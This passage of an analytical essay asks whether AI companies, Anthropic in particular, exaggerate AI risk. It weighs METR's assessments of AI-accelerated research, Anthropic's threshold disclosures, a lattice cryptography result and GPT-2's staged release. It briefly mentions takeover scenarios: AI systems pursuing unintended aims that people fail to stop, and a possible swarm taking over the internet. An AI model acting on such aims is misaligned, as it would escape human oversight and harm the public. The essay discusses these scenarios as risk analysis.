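The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to these accusations in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which calls all the stories about hidden motives "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

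On the first point, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and turned to warning about AI in 2023. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year.

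This is the right kind of comparison because it sets people with a large stake beside people with a smaller one. If only company employees were worried, their jobs would be the obvious explanation. But the survey does not show that outsiders are as worried as the people Moreno quoted. Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within ten years at more than 10%. The survey question, as Alexander quotes it, has no deadline and also counts outcomes in which people survive but lose control. A researcher could answer 10% and still think Hubinger's figure was several times too high. The survey is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the companies made up the danger, but much weaker evidence against the claim that some of their employees exaggerate it.

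For his second point, Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligent AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, said in a 2017 podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing developers would cooperate.

Warnings made in 2013 were not inflated to help a share sale in 2026. Selective emphasis is still possible, because someone can hold a belief for years and talk about it most when it is useful. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, which weakens that suspicion but does not remove it.

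Motivated belief is a more serious possibility, but it probably affects Amodei's view of the remedy more than his view of the danger. He believed that AI was dangerous long before the belief could help him. He has since come to believe that his company makes the world safer by building AI. He argues that Anthropic can set an example that rivals will copy, and that this works better when Anthropic is the leading company. That belief is very convenient for the head of a leading AI company. It may be correct, but the 2013 discussion doesn't support it.

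Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though by Alexander's account refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity. Amodei says that Anthropic has also given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", but his company is still competing and he is describing his own record.

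In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Sharp (2026) grants that AI leaders may be sincere and well-intentioned, but thinks they are zealots who talk mostly to each other and treat every incident as confirmation of what they already feared. Alexander's evidence cannot rebut this charge of honest error or motivated belief, because a record of worrying since 2013 fits it fairly well. Answering Sharp requires checking whether the warnings have been right.

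### Who gains if people dismiss the danger

Far more money depends on AI than on warnings about it, and much of that money would suffer from a slowdown.

| Party | Reason to stress the danger | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | To look powerful and careful, and to shape the rules | To release products sooner and keep investors calm |
| Smaller and open-source developers | Little | To avoid rules written for the leaders |
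| Chipmakers | Little | To keep orders coming |
| Investors in AI | Danger may look like power | To avoid a slowdown that lowers the value of what they own |
| Safety researchers and evaluators | Jobs, donations and contracts | To keep on good terms with companies that give them access |
| Trump administration | Little, while it opposes regulation | AI spending drives economic growth |

LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his company should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, has a financial interest too. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, but he runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

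The same conflict exists inside the companies. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented a plan for AI developers to avoid an arms race by forming a coalition. Hedley recalled to The New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

Benjamin Friedman's theory of exaggerated threats, applied to AI, predicts too little alarm, because a slowdown would cost a few companies and their suppliers a great deal and make everyone else only slightly safer. However, the leading companies would have good reason to support a rule that protects them from competition, as licensing can. The theory therefore gives some reason to suspect a company that asks for licensing, but less reason to suspect one that asks for limits on how fast it can develop AI.

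### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's claims about its own research are unusually easy to compare with an outside assessment. Under its safety policy, the company must judge whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

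METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

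The public sentence was probably true. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Anthropic's fault was leaving out its doubt. Unlike the doubts the CIA left out of its public paper on Iraq, this one would have made the threat look larger, so a company bent on inflating the threat would have included it.

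Anthropic had a reason to prefer the lower figure. Under its policy, crossing the threshold brings closer monitoring of its own development work, ambitious security research and further risk reports open to outside review. A company would not welcome any of these just before a share sale. No published document shows that this influenced the wording, and someone may just have shortened a best guess.

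METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then tested the larger claim, that AI progress had sped up, using internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase by October to AI, and called this a subjective estimate.

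These findings broadly support what Amodei said in September. They also surprised people with less to gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On this question Amodei, the interested party, came closer than informed outsiders, as the US Army and Navy had on Soviet missiles.

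METR stands to get more work if people share Amodei's concern, since he named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted companies to let in. But it said the risk from the July models was low, which an evaluator that cared only about creating demand would be unlikely to do.

The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot check METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made the assessment harder to verify. But METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

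### A threshold met on expectation

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It made this decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, but that this judgment was uncertain.

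There is a good case that this was prudent. Anthropic's policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, and the company says much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show research has sped up, the research is already done. A company that waited for proof would start its precautions late, and the precautions are a small burden compared with losing control of the process. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that the threshold had already been crossed.

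Fear of blame explains the details at least as well. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, after METR's criticism had become public, it said the threshold had been met and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models had exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company for failing to disclose a risk, so one would expect a company protecting itself to put a quiet warning in its prospectus. The timing, soon after METR's criticism, also fits this explanation.

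The advertising theory is a weaker explanation, because a company that wanted to boast would normally tell more people. But the readers of a prospectus are investors it would want to impress, and some may have taken the announcement to mean that Anthropic's models were about to become much better.

Prudence and fear of blame both seem to have played a part, but it's impossible to tell from the public record how much each contributed. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts were among the evidence it redacted. Its next actions will be one useful sign. The policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take itself from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says of the stricter steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

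### The attack on lattice cryptography

AI and security researchers spent several days at the end of November speculating about a "bombshell" in encryption, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic published the results behind the rumors. Unreleased Claude models had helped find these results, which concern lattice cryptography, a method that hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems underlying two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

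Anthropic's description was much calmer than the rumors. The company said that the attack beat earlier methods only for very large keys and had no practical consequences for today's security, and that both standards were still among the strongest available. It added that the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

Outside experts agreed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of 21 experts, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also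 concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

An attack can be a real advance and still be useless, because it may be faster than older attacks only at enormous sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 16 × (log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>2</sup>.

| Size of lattice (n) | Old attack | New attack |
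|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> steps | 2<sup>1024</sup> steps |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>4096</sup> steps | 2<sup>2704</sup> steps |

The new attack performs much better than the other at the larger size, where neither is feasible, and much worse at the smaller one. The real standards keep each component at size 256 and gain strength by adding components, so strengthening them in the usual way does not move them toward the sizes where the new attack does best.

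If anything, the panel sounded more worried than Anthropic, which called its result a limited signal that weaknesses might turn up. The panel thought it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future and urged standards bodies to prepare alternatives based on different mathematics. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, treats the result as a slight weakening of the mathematics and no cause for alarm. So Anthropic did not inflate this threat by any of the definitions.

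This was an easy test for Anthropic to pass, though. Cryptographers could read the mathematics and would have caught an exaggeration within days. The company also didn't need to exaggerate the danger to advertise, because the result was impressive on its own. Its restraint shows that it describes a danger accurately when experts can check, but gives less assurance about claims that rest on redacted forecasts.

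### What employees say in private

If the companies were inflating the threat, their employees should be calmer in private than their leaders are in public. Axios reported roughly the opposite on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

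This makes it hard to believe that executives invented the warnings for outsiders. No one from an AI company has made an admission like those of the officers in the Vietnam dispute, though dozens of people have left and could do so without losing their jobs.

But conversations with a reporter are less private than General Abrams's message to his colleagues. People who want a company to change course have a reason to talk to Axios, so its sources may underrepresent those who think the fears are silly. Two dozen sources also cannot show how common the fears are among thousands of employees.

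Insiders' impressions are not always a good measure either. In informal polls that METR collected, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR thought at the time that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things, but a reader who saw only the first would get a greatly exaggerated idea of how fast AI was advancing. Employees may likewise be right that a model is hard to control but wrong about how much harm it would do.

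### The model OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is one of the few AI warnings old enough to check. GPT-2 was a program that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company initially released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale. Sharp cites the episode as proof that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has been raising false alarms for years.

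OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. No wave of fake news from GPT-2 followed, so the warning was a false alarm about that particular model.

The warning was also hedged. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said that other researchers could probably reproduce the model, and reversed the decision within nine months when the harm did not appear. A cautious warner with a low threshold should behave this way. The general worry proved more accurate than the specific worry about this model, since later models did make spam and fake articles very cheap to produce.

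The motive is harder to settle. The announcement got OpenAI a great deal of attention, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. But Alexander describes Amodei in his OpenAI years as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the work was too dangerous to release, often against colleagues who cared more about the business. Someone who argues this way inside the company is probably not doing it for publicity, although the company may have welcomed the publicity.

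One false alarm should lower a listener's trust only a little, since even someone who gives warnings properly will raise many false alarms. Still, the GPT-2 case shows that people who build a model can overestimate what others will do with it, and employees who say a newer model is too dangerous to release may be making the same mistake.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The claims about research speed, encryption and GPT-2 concerned models that already existed, so other people could examine them or wait to see what happened. Anthropic understated its doubts in one of the two 2026 claims and was accurate in the other. But nobody can examine the kind of warning Moreno complained about, such as a 25% chance of things going very badly.

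Waiting will not help much either. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 1%, and the ten years pass safely. The first expert gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the safe decade favors the second expert's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1. If the catastrophe were human extinction and it happened, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

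An accurate record on present capabilities therefore supports the forecasts only indirectly. METR's work is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Disaster would require further steps, including continued acceleration, systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and people's failure to stop them. A company can be right about the current acceleration and exaggerate the later steps without misreporting a measurement.

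Sharp disputes some of these later steps. He argues that making a biological weapon is very difficult in practice, that launching nuclear weapons almost always requires several people, and that large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are better arguments than speculation about motives, because they matter whatever motives AI executives have. Such obstacles make particular disasters less likely, but they do not block every route to disaster. They would also protect less if AI became much better than people at getting around them, and whether it will is in dispute.

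Some forecasts include dates. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years, so that forecast runs until 2030. The deadline for his botnet forecast falls between March and September 2027. It will be hard to score because he said only that a swarm *could* be capable of taking over the internet by then. If no swarm attempts it, he may have been wrong about the danger, or the companies may have prevented it by taking his advice.
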